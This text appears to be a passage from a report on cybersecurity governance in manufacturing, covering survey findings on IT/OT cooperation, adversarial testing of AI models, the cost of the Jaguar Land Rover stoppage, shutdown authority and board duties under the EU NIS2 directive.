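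Cisco's figures suggest that better information can increase concern. Organisations whose IT and OT teams cooperate closely were 12 percentage points more likely to name cybersecurity as a main obstacle than those whose teams work independently. Cisco's explanation is that teams that work together notice risks that separate teams miss. If two plants each have ten serious weaknesses, and one finds eight while the other finds two, the first will report greater concern, although it is better placed to repair them. Only 20% of Cisco's respondents have full cooperation between IT and OT on cybersecurity, so many of the others may feel safer than they should.

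Measuring risk requires a test or a count of events. A manufacturer can record how many of 1,000 altered images mislead a camera, how many injection attempts get past an engineering assistant's filters, or how long it takes to switch a model off at every site. Managers can then multiply the probability of a failure by its cost and compare this expected loss with the price of a defence. Few companies seem to have such figures for their models. An earlier study by IANS and Artico Search found that only 29% of organisations had carried out adversarial testing, in which specialists try to mislead or misuse a model.

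In the IANS survey, 74% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months said their company had clearly defined who owns AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81% against 50%) and to have a fully staffed team (41% against 9%). Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. They don't show that clear ownership prevents incidents, since a well-run company may have both clear responsibilities and a confident CISO. Still, making ownership clear costs very little, unlike filling every vacancy on a security team.

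### The cost of a halted manufacturer

The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 gives an idea of what a long stoppage costs, though it had nothing to do with AI models. According to Insight on Business, the security trainer Thomas Freeman told a conference for manufacturers in Wisconsin that the attack shut the company down for six weeks, affected 5,000 suppliers and cost the British economy £1.9 billion. That is about £45 million a day over the six weeks. The total is an estimate, and much of it fell on suppliers and dealers who had no say in Jaguar Land Rover's security.

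The company itself switched off systems to contain the attack. A manufacturer that uses trained models in its factories may face a similar choice with less information. If engineers suspect that someone has poisoned the models in its inspection cameras, they need time to find out which models are safe. The plant can keep working in the meantime only if people or conventional equipment can do the inspection.

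A needless stop costs £45 million a day, but a day's hesitation can also be very expensive if it lets an intruder reach more plants. Few security chiefs would want to make such a decision alone, and few boards would want them to. The company should therefore agree in advance on what each person may shut down. A shift leader might be allowed to switch off one model, a plant manager to stop one site and the chief security officer to disconnect a network, while the chief executive decides on a general shutdown. Each of them needs a deputy, because an attack can happen at any hour.

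### Board duties under the NIS2 directive

In the European Union, the board has legal duties in preparing for such decisions. The NIS2 directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity requirements for companies in important sectors, including makers of machinery, vehicles, electronics and electrical equipment. It normally applies to these manufacturers if they have at least 50 employees, or if their turnover and total assets both exceed €10 million. Each member state has to put the directive into national law. Germany, the home of Siemens, Bosch, Körber and Lindal, did so in December 2025.

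Article 20 requires a company's management body, which in Germany is the executive management, to approve the company's cybersecurity measures, supervise their implementation, and take training so that its members can judge the risks. Members can be liable if the company breaches its duties under the directive, though the details depend on national law. Management can leave the daily work to a CISO but can't delegate the approval, so executives who have always treated security as a technical matter now have to understand it themselves.

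The required measures include risk analysis, incident handling, backups, crisis management and supplier security. Companies must report significant incidents by the same first two deadlines as under the Cyber Resilience Act, and must usually send a final report within a month of the second notification. The manufacturers described above would normally count as "important entities", for which member states must set a maximum fine of at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

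The board duties cover the network and information systems a company uses for its operations. That includes AI, although the duties don't mention it, because a trained model that inspects castings or monitors a furnace is part of such a system. Management should therefore ask how the plant would detect a poisoned model and how long it could operate without the model.

NIS2 applies to Körber's own factories and offices, for example, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers the connected machines it sells. A board could approve excellent measures for its own sites and hardly discuss its products. In their 2025 guidance, nine agencies ask for commitment from both the chief executive and the CISO when a plant uses AI, and a manufacturer's board would do well to ask for the same when the company sells AI. The simplest way is to put site and product security on the same agenda and name a person responsible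 for each product that contains a model.
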